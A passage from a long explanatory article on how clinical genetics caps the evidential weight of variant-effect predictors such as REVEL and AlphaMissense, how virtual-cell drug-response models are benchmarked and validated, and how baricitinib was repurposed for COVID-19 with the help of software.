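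A trial can evaluate a test without using it to choose patients' treatment. NCI set this condition before allowing a trial to include the lung cancer test for which the Office of Research Integrity later found 46 switched labels. NCI had no evidence of misconduct, but it was worried about differences between laboratory batches. When NCI obtained the data and code two years later, it found that the model was unstable, and NCI could not reproduce the earlier results. No patient in that trial had received a treatment because of the test.

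## How clinical genetics limits the weight of computer predictions

At Duke, a single computer prediction could decide which drug a patient received. Laboratories that test patients' genes may count a prediction as evidence that a gene variant causes disease, but the rules they follow limit its weight so that it cannot settle the question alone.

### One changed letter

Most genes carry instructions for building a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. A missense variant is a change to a single letter of a gene that replaces one amino acid in the protein with another. Some missense variants damage the protein and cause disease, but many have no noticeable effect.

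A laboratory that finds a genetic variant has to decide whether it causes disease or is harmless. If a woman has a disease-causing variant in BRCA1, a gene that protects against breast and ovarian cancer, she may have her breasts and ovaries removed, her sisters may take the same test, and she may choose to have her embryos tested. If the laboratory mistakes a harmless variant for a disease-causing one, a woman may have surgery she doesn't need, and if it makes the opposite mistake, she may miss the screening that would have found a tumour early.

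Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of classified variants, are of uncertain significance. This means laboratories can't tell whether the variants cause disease, and doctors are not supposed to base treatment on them.

A variant-effect predictor estimates whether a change to a protein will do damage, using the protein's sequence, structure and evolutionary history. Developers have produced more than 400 such predictors. REVEL combines the scores of several older ones, while AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, uses newer methods from protein-structure prediction. Both give nearly any missense variant a score between 0 and 1, so a prediction is often the only evidence available. But Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022)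 point out in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* that developers built several predictors mainly to find candidates for experiments, not to classify patients' variants.

### One line of evidence among several

In 2015, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology published 28 criteria for judging whether a genetic variant causes disease. Each criterion counts for or against that conclusion and has a grade, such as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Rules for combining the grades place the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. Computer predictions could count only as supporting evidence, the weakest grade, and only if several predictors agreed.

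Tavtigian and colleagues showed in 2018 that these verbal grades fit Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. They assumed a variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic before the laboratory looks at the evidence. They took "likely pathogenic" to mean a probability of at least 90%, and "pathogenic" at least 99%.

The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by a factor, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. The factor is 350 for very strong evidence, 18.7 (the square root of 350) for strong evidence, 4.33 (the fourth root) for moderate evidence, and 2.08 (the eighth root) for supporting evidence.

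Strong evidence raises the odds to 18.7 × 1/9, or 2.08. That is a probability of 2.08/(1 + 2.08), or 68%. Supporting evidence raises the odds to only 0.23, a probability of 19%.

Pejaver and colleagues used different constants. They estimated that only 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. Evidence has to be stronger to raise this lower starting probability to 90%, so their factor for very strong evidence is 1,124.

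| Grade | Points | Factor, from 10% | Resulting probability | Factor, from 4.41% | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% | 2.41 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% | 5.79 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% | 33.5 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% | 1,124 | 98% |

Strong evidence alone falls short of 90% in both versions. Multiplying factors is the same as adding points, so a laboratory can add points instead of calculating odds. Six points give 90% and ten give more than 99%. Several of the 2015 combinations for "likely pathogenic" add up to exactly six: one strong and one moderate, three moderate, two moderate and two supporting, or one moderate and four supporting. The committee had chosen these combinations by judgment, so the match is some evidence that the formula describes what geneticists meant.

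### Turning scores into grades

Neither constant determines how much evidence a REVEL score of 0.8 provides. To find out, Pejaver and colleagues collected 11,834 missense variants already classified in ClinVar. They excluded variants they could identify as having been used to train the predictors.

For each score, they compared the numbers of pathogenic and benign variants within a narrow window of similar scores, correcting for the much larger share of pathogenic variants in ClinVar than in the population. They gave a score a grade only if the conservative end of the estimate passed the required factor at that score and at every more extreme one. They then checked the grades on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later, and the strong grade held up for every predictor that had reached it.

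Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues applied the same method to AlphaMissense and two other newer predictors in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (2025).

| Evidence | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic, strong | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
| Pathogenic, moderate | 0.773–0.931 | 0.906–0.989 |
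| Pathogenic, supporting | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 |
| None | 0.291–0.643 | 0.170–0.791 |
| Benign, supporting | 0.184–0.290 | 0.100–0.169 |
| Benign, moderate or stronger | 0.183 or less | 0.099 or less |

AlphaMissense's developers set their own cut-off for "likely pathogenic" at 0.564, which is in the range that counts as no evidence. Bergquist and colleagues also object to the label, because in a clinic "likely pathogenic" means a conclusion based on several kinds of evidence.

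The default for CADD, an older predictor still in common use, was worse. Its developers recommended treating a score of 20 or more as a sign of damage. But a variant scoring about 20 had a factor of 0.157, which lowers the probability that it is pathogenic from 4.41% to under 1%. A laboratory using the default would have counted moderate evidence that the variant was harmless as evidence that it was harmful.

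ClinGen, the consortium behind both calibrations, now recommends that laboratories choose one calibrated predictor before seeing its score. Otherwise, they could try several and report the most alarming score. Predictors disagree often enough for this to matter. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports that AlphaMissense rated as benign 337 of 2,180 uncertain variants that already had computational evidence of harm.

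### Where the other points come from

A variant with the highest possible REVEL score has four points and needs two more. A laboratory can look for them in several places:

- **Population frequency.** If a variant is too common for the disease it supposedly causes, it is almost certainly harmless. Rarity counts only slightly in favour of harm, because most rare variants are harmless too.
- **Family data.** The variant should appear in the relatives who have the disease and be absent from those who don't. A new variant in a sick child whose parents both lack it also counts.
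- **Laboratory assays.** Researchers put the variant into cells and measure whether the protein still works.

The same arithmetic applies to assays as to predictors. *Systematic functional evaluation of CNGA1 missense variants associated with retinitis pigmentosa* describes a test of 86 variants in a gene linked to inherited blindness. The assay's factor was 18.7, exactly the threshold for strong evidence, so an abnormal result alone would also leave a variant with a 68% probability of causing disease. Combined with existing evidence, the assay results changed the classification of 73% of the variants.

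Three kinds of evidence may agree and still not be enough to classify a variant. *Mild-cerebellar ataxia due to impaired mitochondrial function caused by the MSTO1 variations* describes a rare variant that appeared in the affected family members and came with signs of damage in laboratory tests. Its rarity and its presence in those relatives earned one point each and the laboratory results earned two, but the total of four left its classification uncertain.

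### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose a variant has a strong REVEL score (four points) and lies in a part of the protein known to be critical (two points), for a total of six, which makes it likely pathogenic. But REVEL may have scored it highly because evolution has preserved that part of the protein, which is also a sign that the part is critical. If the overlap is complete, the two extra points add no information, and the probability that the variant is pathogenic is still 68%. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit these two kinds of evidence to four points in total.

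Newer predictors create more overlaps of this kind. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes one built on functional evidence. If that predictor learned from an assay of a patient's variant, and the laboratory gave four points to the prediction and four to the assay, the laboratory would calculate a 97% probability that the variant is pathogenic from what might be one experiment. AlphaMissense was trained partly on variants found in the general population, which were labelled harmless, so its score may also overlap a little with the point for rarity.

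Predictions can also affect the data used to test them. ClinVar lists some variants as pathogenic partly because a predictor gave them a high score, and a calibration that includes them will make any similar predictor look more accurate than it is. The updated Epic sepsis model had a similar problem because its alerts could prompt the treatment that made a patient count as a case of sepsis. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record which predictor, version and score a laboratory used, so that later calibrations can leave out variants classified partly on the basis of such scores.

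### Thresholds that do not fit every gene

Pejaver and colleagues pooled variants from about 1,900 genes and set the same thresholds for all of them. Pooling gave them enough data, but genes differ in how well they tolerate change. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of rare missense variants that are pathogenic in each of 648 genes and found a range from almost zero to 32%. If a prediction multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 18.7, the probability would reach 16% in a gene where the share is 1%, but 90% in a gene where it is 32%, even without family or laboratory evidence.

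Predictors also perform better in some genes than in others. In MSH2, a gene whose harmful variants greatly raise the risk of bowel cancer, the general REVEL thresholds gave evidence for the correct classification of 53% of known variants, compared with 93% for gene-specific thresholds. The 93% figure may be too high, because the same variants helped to set the gene-specific thresholds. Gene-specific thresholds did at least as well as the general ones in 75 of 101 genes.

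The right thresholds are different for BRCA1. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* finds that AlphaMissense works well for this gene when scores up to 0.65 count as evidence that a variant is benign. A BRCA1 variant's score of 0.60 therefore counts as likely pathogenic by the developers' cut-off, as no evidence either way under the general thresholds, and as evidence that the variant is benign under the BRCA1 thresholds.

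This is the most serious objection to the calibrated grades, and it has only a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues could calibrate 132 genes individually, about 3% of those linked to disease. For another 2,637, they pooled parts of different proteins that had similar patterns of scores, assuming that their pathogenic and benign variants would also be similarly distributed. Nobody can check that assumption well in genes with hardly any known variants, which is where a laboratory is most likely to have only a prediction to go on.

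### Is the limit too low?

The 2015 limit was too low for the best predictors. For example, a rare variant that has a REVEL score of 0.95 and appears in the affected relatives had three points under the old rule, one for each kind of evidence, and a 50% probability of being pathogenic. With the calibrated grades, it has six points and is classified as likely pathogenic. For seven years, laboratories following the rule had to ignore most of the evidence from a very high score, so some patients presumably went without a diagnosis.

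Some geneticists worried that the new grades would produce too many strong predictions. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one strongly predicted variant per person, ranging from zero to four. A laboratory can manage to investigate that many. But a strong prediction should not decide a diagnosis, because about half of these patients or more would then have been diagnosed whether or not the variant had anything to do with their illness.

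The 90% standard does not suit every decision. The formula for the action threshold, *H*/(*H* + *B*), gives 90% when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct decision does good. Removing healthy ovaries may come close to that ratio for some women. The ratio is much lower for an extra breast scan each year, which a 68% chance that a variant is harmful could easily justify.

I think the high standard is defensible for the classification itself, because the laboratory does not know how it will be used. The same report may reach a surgeon, the patient's sister and a fertility clinic. A pathogenic variant also may never make its carrier ill, and it may not explain a particular patient's symptoms. Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, treats deciding whether it explains the symptoms as a separate task that the rules do not cover. But if a report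 gives only the label "uncertain", a doctor cannot tell whether the probability that the variant is pathogenic is 10% (zero points) or 81% (five points), which could help in deciding whether to offer a scan.

### Laboratories that apply the rules differently

Recent papers suggest that laboratories vary in how well they observe the limits on computer predictions. *Likely Pathogenic/Pathogenic Variants in the Spliceosome Complex Genes* counted agreement among several predictors as moderate evidence, which the 2015 rule did not allow and the calibration does not support. *Clinical Impact of Germline Multigene Sequencing in Pediatric Cohorts*, a study of children with tumours, used a platform that drew on six predictors, including SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. Pejaver and colleagues had found that no combination of those three amounted to even supporting evidence at the developers' cut-offs.

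Laner gives examples of miscounted evidence. In one, somebody had called a variant likely pathogenic, which requires a probability of at least 90%, but the evidence was worth at most two points, or 32%. He advises geneticists to assume that a variant is harmless and try to refute that, and never to adopt a classification from a database, paper or AI tool without looking for the evidence behind it.

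Shared guidance may make laboratories more consistent. The Cancer Variant Interpretation Group UK began in 2017 with this aim for NHS laboratories. Garrett and Allen (2026) report in *Cancer Variant Interpretation Group UK (CanVIG-UK)* that 96.9% of 163 members surveyed found its recommendations very or extremely useful. However, the survey measured satisfaction. Sending the same variants to every laboratory and comparing the answers would better test consistency.

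### The draft standard of 2026

ACMG, ClinGen and two professional bodies have drafted the next standard, known as version 4.0. It replaces the current rules for combining verbal ratings of evidence with a points system. It also divides uncertain variants into high, middle and low, which would answer part of the complaint about uninformative reports. According to ACMG (2025), the draft separates observations of people from predictive and functional data. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, also a draft, adds up the points within each group and caps the total, which limits how much overlapping evidence can count.

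In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave experienced laboratories the same supporting evidence on 30 variants. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side.

One result could considerably change the role of predictions. The draft gave eight points to a missense variant listed as having "predict data only", and all 25 classifications were likely pathogenic. Only 8% of the curators disagreed with that classification. The poster does not break down the eight points, which may include points for known harmful variants at the same place in the protein as well as for a computer score. Zifo's *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025), a software vendor's account of an earlier version of the draft, also describes a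 variant reaching "likely pathogenic" on a single type of evidence.

If the final standard allows this, a patient could receive a likely pathogenic result for a variant that no one has observed in a sick person or tested in a cell. The agreement among curators doesn't support allowing it, because they were all following the same instructions. Showing whether nine in ten variants classified this way cause disease would require checking the classifications against variants whose effects are known from other evidence.

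Zifo expected the final version by mid-2026, but ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) reports that a third pilot launched on 14 July and that the points calculator was corrected again later that month. ClinGen warns that the calculator is for testing the draft, not for clinical use, so laboratories still have to classify patients' variants under the 2015 rules and the calibrated grades.

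### Could other fields use a cap?

Unlike many fields, genetics has thousands of variants with known classifications, available in ClinVar, and a laboratory can often wait weeks for a relative's blood sample. A doctor who suspects sepsis has only a few hours, and examining a patient unnecessarily does little harm, so requiring independent evidence before acting on any alert would be a bad rule. A cap on the weight of predictions suits decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait for more evidence, such as removing an organ or giving patients an untested drug.

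The rule against double counting would be useful even for sepsis alerts, because a score can rise in response to the doctor's own orders.

Another field would also have to work out its own starting probability. The model that screened the 4,000 compounds had a factor of 18 (90% divided by 5%), which is very nearly strong evidence by the standards of genetics. The same factor would raise a variant's probability from 10% to 67%, but it raised a compound's only to 15% because so few compounds worked to begin with.

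## Cell models used to propose experiments

Computer models now predict how a drug would affect the genes of a type of cell it has never been tested on. Nobody has a collection of known results to check these predictions against, whereas geneticists can check a variant-effect score against thousands of variants they have already classified. Several developers tell users to treat the predictions as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. This is already the stated norm in the field, but following it is largely voluntary.

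### From gene activity to a ranked list

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the number of RNA copies shows how active the gene is. A cell's expression profile is the activity of all its genes. Drugs change this profile, and so does switching a gene off.

The models, often called virtual cells, predict the new profile from the old one. Miao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *CytoWave*. Their model takes the profile of an untreated cell, the gene or genes to be altered, and labels for conditions such as species and cell line. It then predicts the activity of each gene after the change. The researchers collected 24.7 million cells from 42 datasets to train and test it. Models of drug effects take a description of the drug's molecule instead of a gene.

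Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *PerturbCellRL*), so no experiment can measure the same cell before and after treatment. The models therefore learn by comparing treated cells with untreated ones.

In an invented example, a researcher wants a drug that makes diseased cells look more like healthy ones. She measures the activity of three genes in both kinds of cell, on a scale where one unit is a doubling. The model then predicts the activity of those genes in the diseased cells after each of three drugs.

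| Gene | Diseased | Healthy | After drug 1 | After drug 2 | After drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total distance from healthy | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

Adding up each drug's distances from the healthy profile ranks drug 1 first, drug 2 second and drug 3 last. A real screen does the same with thousands of genes and often thousands of drugs, and the laboratory then tests the highest-ranked drugs.

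The ranking depends on the scoring rule, which the researcher chose. If gene C alone caused the disease, drug 2 would come first. *CellPrism* (2026) describes the predicted profiles as hard for drug-discovery experts to interpret, so a user may see little more than the final ranking. The model also has no information on whether a more normal profile would make a patient better.

### Disclaimers and licences

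In *Beyond Independent Genes*, Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026) present their model, scBIG, as a way to generate hypotheses and state that it "does not constitute a clinical diagnostic tool". They ask for rigorous tests in cells and in living organisms before any therapeutic use. Wu and colleagues offer PerturbCellRL for prioritising hypotheses, "not as a replacement for experimental validation", and ask for independent experiments.

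Wu and colleagues are more helpful about when to be careful, warning that predictions can fail for drugs or gene changes unlike those in the training data, and for cell states that are poorly represented there. A user can check for both conditions. But neither paper defines "rigorous" or "independent", so a company could run one cell experiment and claim to have complied.

Developers also describe larger ambitions. Wu and colleagues hope to support personalised medicine by reducing reliance on costly laboratory work, and *D2R2* (2026) lists predicting how individual patients will respond among the possible benefits of virtual cells. These hopes are compatible with the disclaimers if the models only shorten the list of experiments, but not if a hospital skips the experiments and gives a patient the top-ranked drug.

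The models' licences differ more than their disclaimers do. The code for scGPT, a widely used model of single cells, has an MIT licence, which allows any use. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, restricts the weights of its State model to non-commercial use. This restriction protects Arc's commercial interests more than it protects patients, because a university hospital can treat patients non-commercially.

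Google DeepMind warns that predictions from its variant-effect predictor, AlphaMissense, have not been validated or approved for clinical use. ClinGen has since calibrated the scores, and laboratories can now count them as evidence in patients' reports. Such a warning is best read as describing the evidence at release, which others can add to.

Little enforces any of this. Conferences can ask for a statement about a model's impact, but they do not track how people use the model. The owner of a restricted model could sue a user for misuse, but would first have to find out about it. The main barrier comes from regulators, who normally require laboratory and animal data before they allow a company to test a new compound in people.

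That barrier is much lower for drugs already on sale. Wu and colleagues tested PerturbCellRL on combinations that included sorafenib and crizotinib, which doctors already prescribe for cancer, and curcumin, which is sold as a supplement. A doctor or patient could act on a prediction about these without asking anyone, so these predictions most need a disclaimer.

### Users who do not wait

Researchers do not always wait for validation. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a neural network that Marai's group built in 2025 to find regions of interest in three-dimensional microscope images. Several organisations were eager to use it months before the group had finished validating it and published the results. Marai and colleagues think people wanted it because it did a job they needed and seemed to work well enough.

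The group admits that since 2024 it has used another team's program for finding the outlines of cells in images without ever checking how that team validated it. It also saw clinicians trust a model of individual patients unconditionally, in cases where the developers knew that some of the predictions were wrong.

These anecdotes come from people who build such tools, and they do not include a count of the users who did check. An organisation that wanted a tool early was not necessarily misusing it, since it might have planned its own tests. None of the programs predicts how cells respond to drugs. Still, the examples suggest that expertise does not make people ask for validation when a tool saves them work. Errors in cell outlines could also go unnoticed in the data used to train or test a cell model.

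### Unseen donors, genes and drugs

Developers usually report high scores for their cell models. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *VCBench* how well models maintain such scores when applied to something new. They ran six prediction models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies.

| What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| A donor | Correlation with the real changes above 0.9 for all nine methods, but only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes correct |
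| A pair of genes, neither seen before | Wrong direction for about 36% of the most strongly affected genes |
| A pair of genes, both seen separately or in other pairs | Wrong direction for about 23% of those genes; fewer than 20% of the top 50 correct for every method |
| Drugs with unfamiliar structures | Direction right for about 81% of affected genes in two methods, but the predicted changes less than 30% of the real size |
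| A separate study of the same cell line | Direction right for 57% to 63% of affected genes, where guessing gives 50% |

The correlation was above 0.9, but all the donors' cells had received the same immune signal, so a model could probably score well by predicting the average response of the donors it had seen. That prediction would not help a researcher who wants to know how one patient's cells differ.

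The ranking also depends on the size of the predicted changes. Suppose the three drugs in the invented example change every gene in the predicted direction, but the model has predicted only 30% of the size of each change. Drug 1 then lowers gene A from 8 to about 1.3, far below the healthy level of 5, and also overshoots on gene B. Its total distance from healthy is 8, no better than with no treatment. Drugs 2 and 3 end up at 7 and about 7.3, so drug 1, which was at the top of the list, is actually the worst of the three at this dose, though it might be the best at a lower one.

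The result for the separate study comes closest to external validation here. All the studies used K562, a leukaemia cell line, yet surprisingly little of what the models learned carried over. The figure was 57% when Mao and colleagues pooled the training studies, and 61% to 63% when they first used untreated cells to correct for differences between studies. More data did not always help, since adding one dataset improved all six measures on average, while adding another from the same group of experiments worsened all six.

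The six prediction models do not include State or scBIG, so the results may understate how well the newest models perform. Mao and colleagues did not systematically test whether predictions stay accurate across doses or over time, which a doctor would need to know.

### Complex models against simple ones

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that none of seven deep-learning models outperformed deliberately simple methods. For gene changes absent from the training data, the models did not even outperform a method that always predicts the average response to the other gene changes.

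Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, at first reached a similar conclusion for drugs. They used data from a prediction contest in which models learn from 14,026 compounds tested on THP-1, a line of human leukaemia cells. They held out compounds whose chemical core was missing from the training set, and scored each prediction by its weighted squared error:

error = Σ *w*(predicted activity − real activity)²

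The sum runs over all the genes, and *w* is the weight of each gene. Bisht and Agarwal began with weights that favoured genes whose activity varies little, and a simple linear model came first. They then switched to the contest's official weights, which favour genes whose activity a given drug changes more than other drugs do.

| Method | Rank with first weights | Rank with contest weights | Error with contest weights |
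|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 2 | 1 | 0.498 |
| Deep network with data on similar drugs | 3 | 2 | 0.501 |
| Average of the most similar drugs | 6 | 3 | 0.511 |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 4 | 4 | 0.511 |
| Linear model, structural fingerprints | 1 | 5 | 0.513 |
| Average response to all drugs | 5 | 6 | 0.539 |

The two rankings are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.2. Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change when they describe the ranking as almost reversed, since a full reversal would give a correlation of −1. But the top model in the first ranking fell to fifth in the second, so anyone who used the first ranking to choose a model would have chosen badly by the second.

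The contest weights seem better for choosing experiments. If a drug strongly affects ten genes out of 13,000, a model can predict the other 12,990 well and still miss the effects that make the drug worth testing. Even so, the best network's error is only 8% lower than the error from predicting the same average response for every drug. The laboratory most needs to know how many of the drugs it can afford to test will work, and neither set of weights measures that.

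The network that also used information about similar drugs estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. Its average error rose steadily from 0.15 units for the predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty to 0.43 for those with the highest. A laboratory could test the more certain predictions first, though the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was only 0.33.

Other results also favour newer models. Bisht and Agarwal cite Miller and colleagues, who in 2026 found across 14 datasets that deep learning can beat simple baselines when the measures are well calibrated. Ruan and colleagues report that scBIG beat a strong linear baseline on most measures for pairs of unseen genes. It scored 0.83 against the baseline's 0.61 for finding the affected genes, although the baseline had a slightly lower average error. So complex models can now beat simple ones, but *PRAXIS-VirtualCell*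 (2026) summarises the earlier evidence as showing that their advantage often depends on the dataset, the task and the measure.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the simple method is competitive. To predict the effect of changing two genes at once, their additive baseline adds the average profiles after changing each gene alone and subtracts the average untreated profile. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.891 with the real ones, slightly above PerturbCellRL's 0.890. PerturbCellRL was far better at matching the variation between individual cells, but the baseline could not do well on that measure because it produces one average cell and copies it 128 times.

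Comparisons between rival models need the same care. Ruan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both tested older models on pairs of genes from the same 2019 experiment. Their correlations for one model, GEARS, are nearly the same (0.713 and 0.709), but for State, Ruan and colleagues report 0.24 and Wu and colleagues 0.75. They used different numbers of genes and may have used different test pairs, but it is not obvious why this would affect State so much more than GEARS. One of the teams may have trained State in a way that did not suit it, so outperforming State could be very weak evidence that a new model is good.

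The best model in a comparison can still be too weak to guide a choice. On a line of retinal cells, scBIG scored higher than any other model at matching each prediction to the gene that the experimenters had changed, but its score was 0.552, where chance is 0.5.

### Many cells from few people

A dataset of a million cells may come from ten people. Cells from one person resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the disease or the drug, so a model can learn to recognise the person instead. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, found this grouping of cells by person in many published studies that reported accuracy near 100%.

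One proposed check needs no laboratory work. Researchers shuffle the labels between whole specimens, so that all the cells from one person still share a label, and then train the model again. If it does as well with the meaningless labels, its original accuracy is not evidence that it detected the condition the real labels describe. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Wadduwage and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated". A network told the two groups apart accurately, although no treatment existed, because it could learn to recognise each digit.

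The check also shows when a study has too few people. With three resistant and three sensitive specimens, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping all the labels gives the model the same task, so at least two of the 20 assignments will match the original accuracy. The *p*-value therefore cannot fall below 10%, even with a million cells from each specimen. With five specimens in each group, there are 252 possible assignments, and the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.8%.

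### A sequence of laboratory tests

A laboratory that receives a ranked list of drugs has to find out whether they work, and may also want to know whether the model chooses well, which requires different tests. The first three steps below test the model, and the others test the drugs.

1. **Fix the predictions.** The researchers give the ranked list, the model version and their definition of success to someone outside the team before the experiment starts. This excludes choosing the successes afterwards. If a team tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%.
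2. **Test predicted failures too.** The person taking the measurements should not know which drugs the model favoured. If 12 of 30 favoured drugs work, the model looks useful. If 11 of 30 predicted failures also work, it has added almost nothing, and the assay may simply respond to most drugs.
3. **Include a simple baseline.** Another 30 drugs could be the ones most similar in structure to a drug that already works. If these do as well, the laboratory did not need the complex model.
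4. **Measure several doses.** The researchers record the effect and count the surviving cells at each dose. This excludes drugs that change gene activity only by poisoning the cell, and drugs that need a higher concentration than a patient's blood could safely reach. The contest data on THP-1 cells cover a single dose, so a model trained on them has learned nothing about others.
5. **Repeat with a second assay and in a second laboratory.** A drug that glows can produce a false signal in an assay that measures light, but not in one that weighs or counts something else. Another laboratory, with its own cells and supplies, can expose a mislabelled cell line or a contaminated batch.
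6. **Use tissue from several patients.** Cell lines change over years of growth in a dish. Fresh tissue excludes effects that exist only in such a line. Twelve patients with a thousand cells each are more informative here than one patient with 12,000.
7. **Test animals.** This excludes many drugs that never reach the diseased tissue or are toxic at the dose required, but not all those that would fail in people.

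The steps with the model cost relatively little, because a laboratory that has set up an assay for 30 drugs can often run 90. A team with money for only 30 may reasonably test only drugs the model favoured, since it wants to find a treatment more than to evaluate the model. If one works, the team can take it through steps 4 to 7, but it cannot claim that the model did better than chance at finding the drug.

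If a laboratory tests 30 drugs that the model predicted would fail and finds that none work, the true share of working drugs among the predicted failures could still be as high as about 10%. In a library of thousands, that could be hundreds of useful drugs that the laboratory never tests.

### Silmitasertib

In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced that experiments in living cells had confirmed a prediction from their model C2S-Scale. C2S-Scale is a language model that represents a cell's expression profile as a sentence of gene names, ordered by activity.

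The researchers wanted to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface (antigen presentation), and immune cells use these fragments to recognise tumours, but many tumours display too few. Interferon, an immune signal, increases antigen presentation. The researchers looked for a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal but have no effect where there was no signal.

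The researchers ran more than 4,000 drugs through the model in two settings: patient samples with some interferon signalling, and isolated cell lines with no immune surroundings. The model predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would strongly increase antigen presentation in the patient samples but have little effect in the cell lines.

The laboratory then tested human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together, they increased antigen presentation by about 50%.

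This is better evidence than a single positive result, because the model had also predicted that the drug would do little on its own. A drug that raised antigen presentation in any cell would have failed that part of the test. But the announcement gave laboratory results for only one drug, so it does not show how many of the model's other suggestions would work. It also included no laboratory comparison of silmitasertib with drugs chosen by a simpler method, so the experiment is better evidence that the drug has the predicted effect than that the model is good at choosing drugs.

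The drug is still far from being a treatment for this purpose. Immune cells have to find the extra fragments, recognise them as foreign and kill the tumour, and nobody knows whether a 50% increase is enough. Google's announcement reported no tests of the combination in animals or patients, and Google said that further preclinical and clinical work was needed.

Doctors had already given silmitasertib to people in cancer trials, including patients with bile duct cancer, so researchers know something about safe doses and side effects. A trial of the combination could therefore start sooner than one using an untried compound, and a patient with no other options might reasonably join it. Outside a trial, an oncologist who used silmitasertib to boost interferon would be relying on experiments in a dish. By contrast, baricitinib, another drug repurposed with the help of software, has passed randomised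 trials in patients with COVID-19.

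## Baricitinib for COVID-19, from software suggestion to randomised trials

Baricitinib is a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis, an immune disease of the joints. In early 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London drug-discovery company, used software to identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and randomised trials later showed that it reduces deaths. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* calls this one of the clearest examples of AI-assisted repurposing (finding a new use for an existing drug). The case is good evidence for testing a prediction before relying on it, but much weaker evidence that software chooses drugs well.

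### Drugs, proteins and diseases in one graph

A knowledge graph represents drugs, proteins, diseases and processes in the body as points, and the known relationships between them as links. *Pattern Recognition Algorithms in Pharmacogenomics and Drug Repurposing* explains that software can use the pattern of known links to propose a missing one, such as a link from a drug to a disease. A few links show how this works for baricitinib.

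| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | blocks | JAK1 and JAK2 |
| JAK1 and JAK2 | pass on signals for | inflammation |
| Inflammation | damages the lungs in | severe COVID-19 |
| Baricitinib | blocks | AAK1 |
| AAK1 | helps to regulate | endocytosis |
| Endocytosis | may let into cells | the COVID-19 virus |

No paper had yet connected baricitinib with COVID-19, but the two were linked indirectly through inflammation and viral entry. The link through viral entry involves endocytosis, the process by which a cell folds its outer membrane around something and draws it in.

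BenevolentAI's graph combined dozens of databases with links that a program had extracted from scientific papers. In January 2020 the graph contained little about the new virus. The company's own account, *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), reports that the program added about 40,000 links from recent papers on coronaviruses.

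Some of those links were probably wrong. When the scientists asked for the human proteins most closely tied to the virus, the top result was ACE2, which the virus does use to attach to cells. The second was corneodesmosin, a skin protein with no obvious role in the infection. It is also known as "S protein", the usual short name for the virus's spike, so the program may have treated the two as the same protein.

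### From 16 drugs to one

The scientists reached baricitinib within 48 hours, in four steps.

1. They asked the graph for the human proteins most associated with the virus, got 556, and drew a network of how these affect one another.
2. They searched the literature for proteins that papers mention in the same paragraph as viral entry, and kept those already in the network. A small cluster around endocytosis, including AAK1, stood out.
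3. They added more proteins linked to endocytosis and to inflammation, which brought the network to 657.
4. They asked for approved drugs that block proteins in both the endocytosis cluster and the inflammation cluster. The graph returned 16.

Human judgment shaped most of this process. The scientists had decided beforehand that they wanted a drug with both antiviral and anti-inflammatory effects. The first network also contained clusters for blood clotting and cholesterol, which another team might have pursued.

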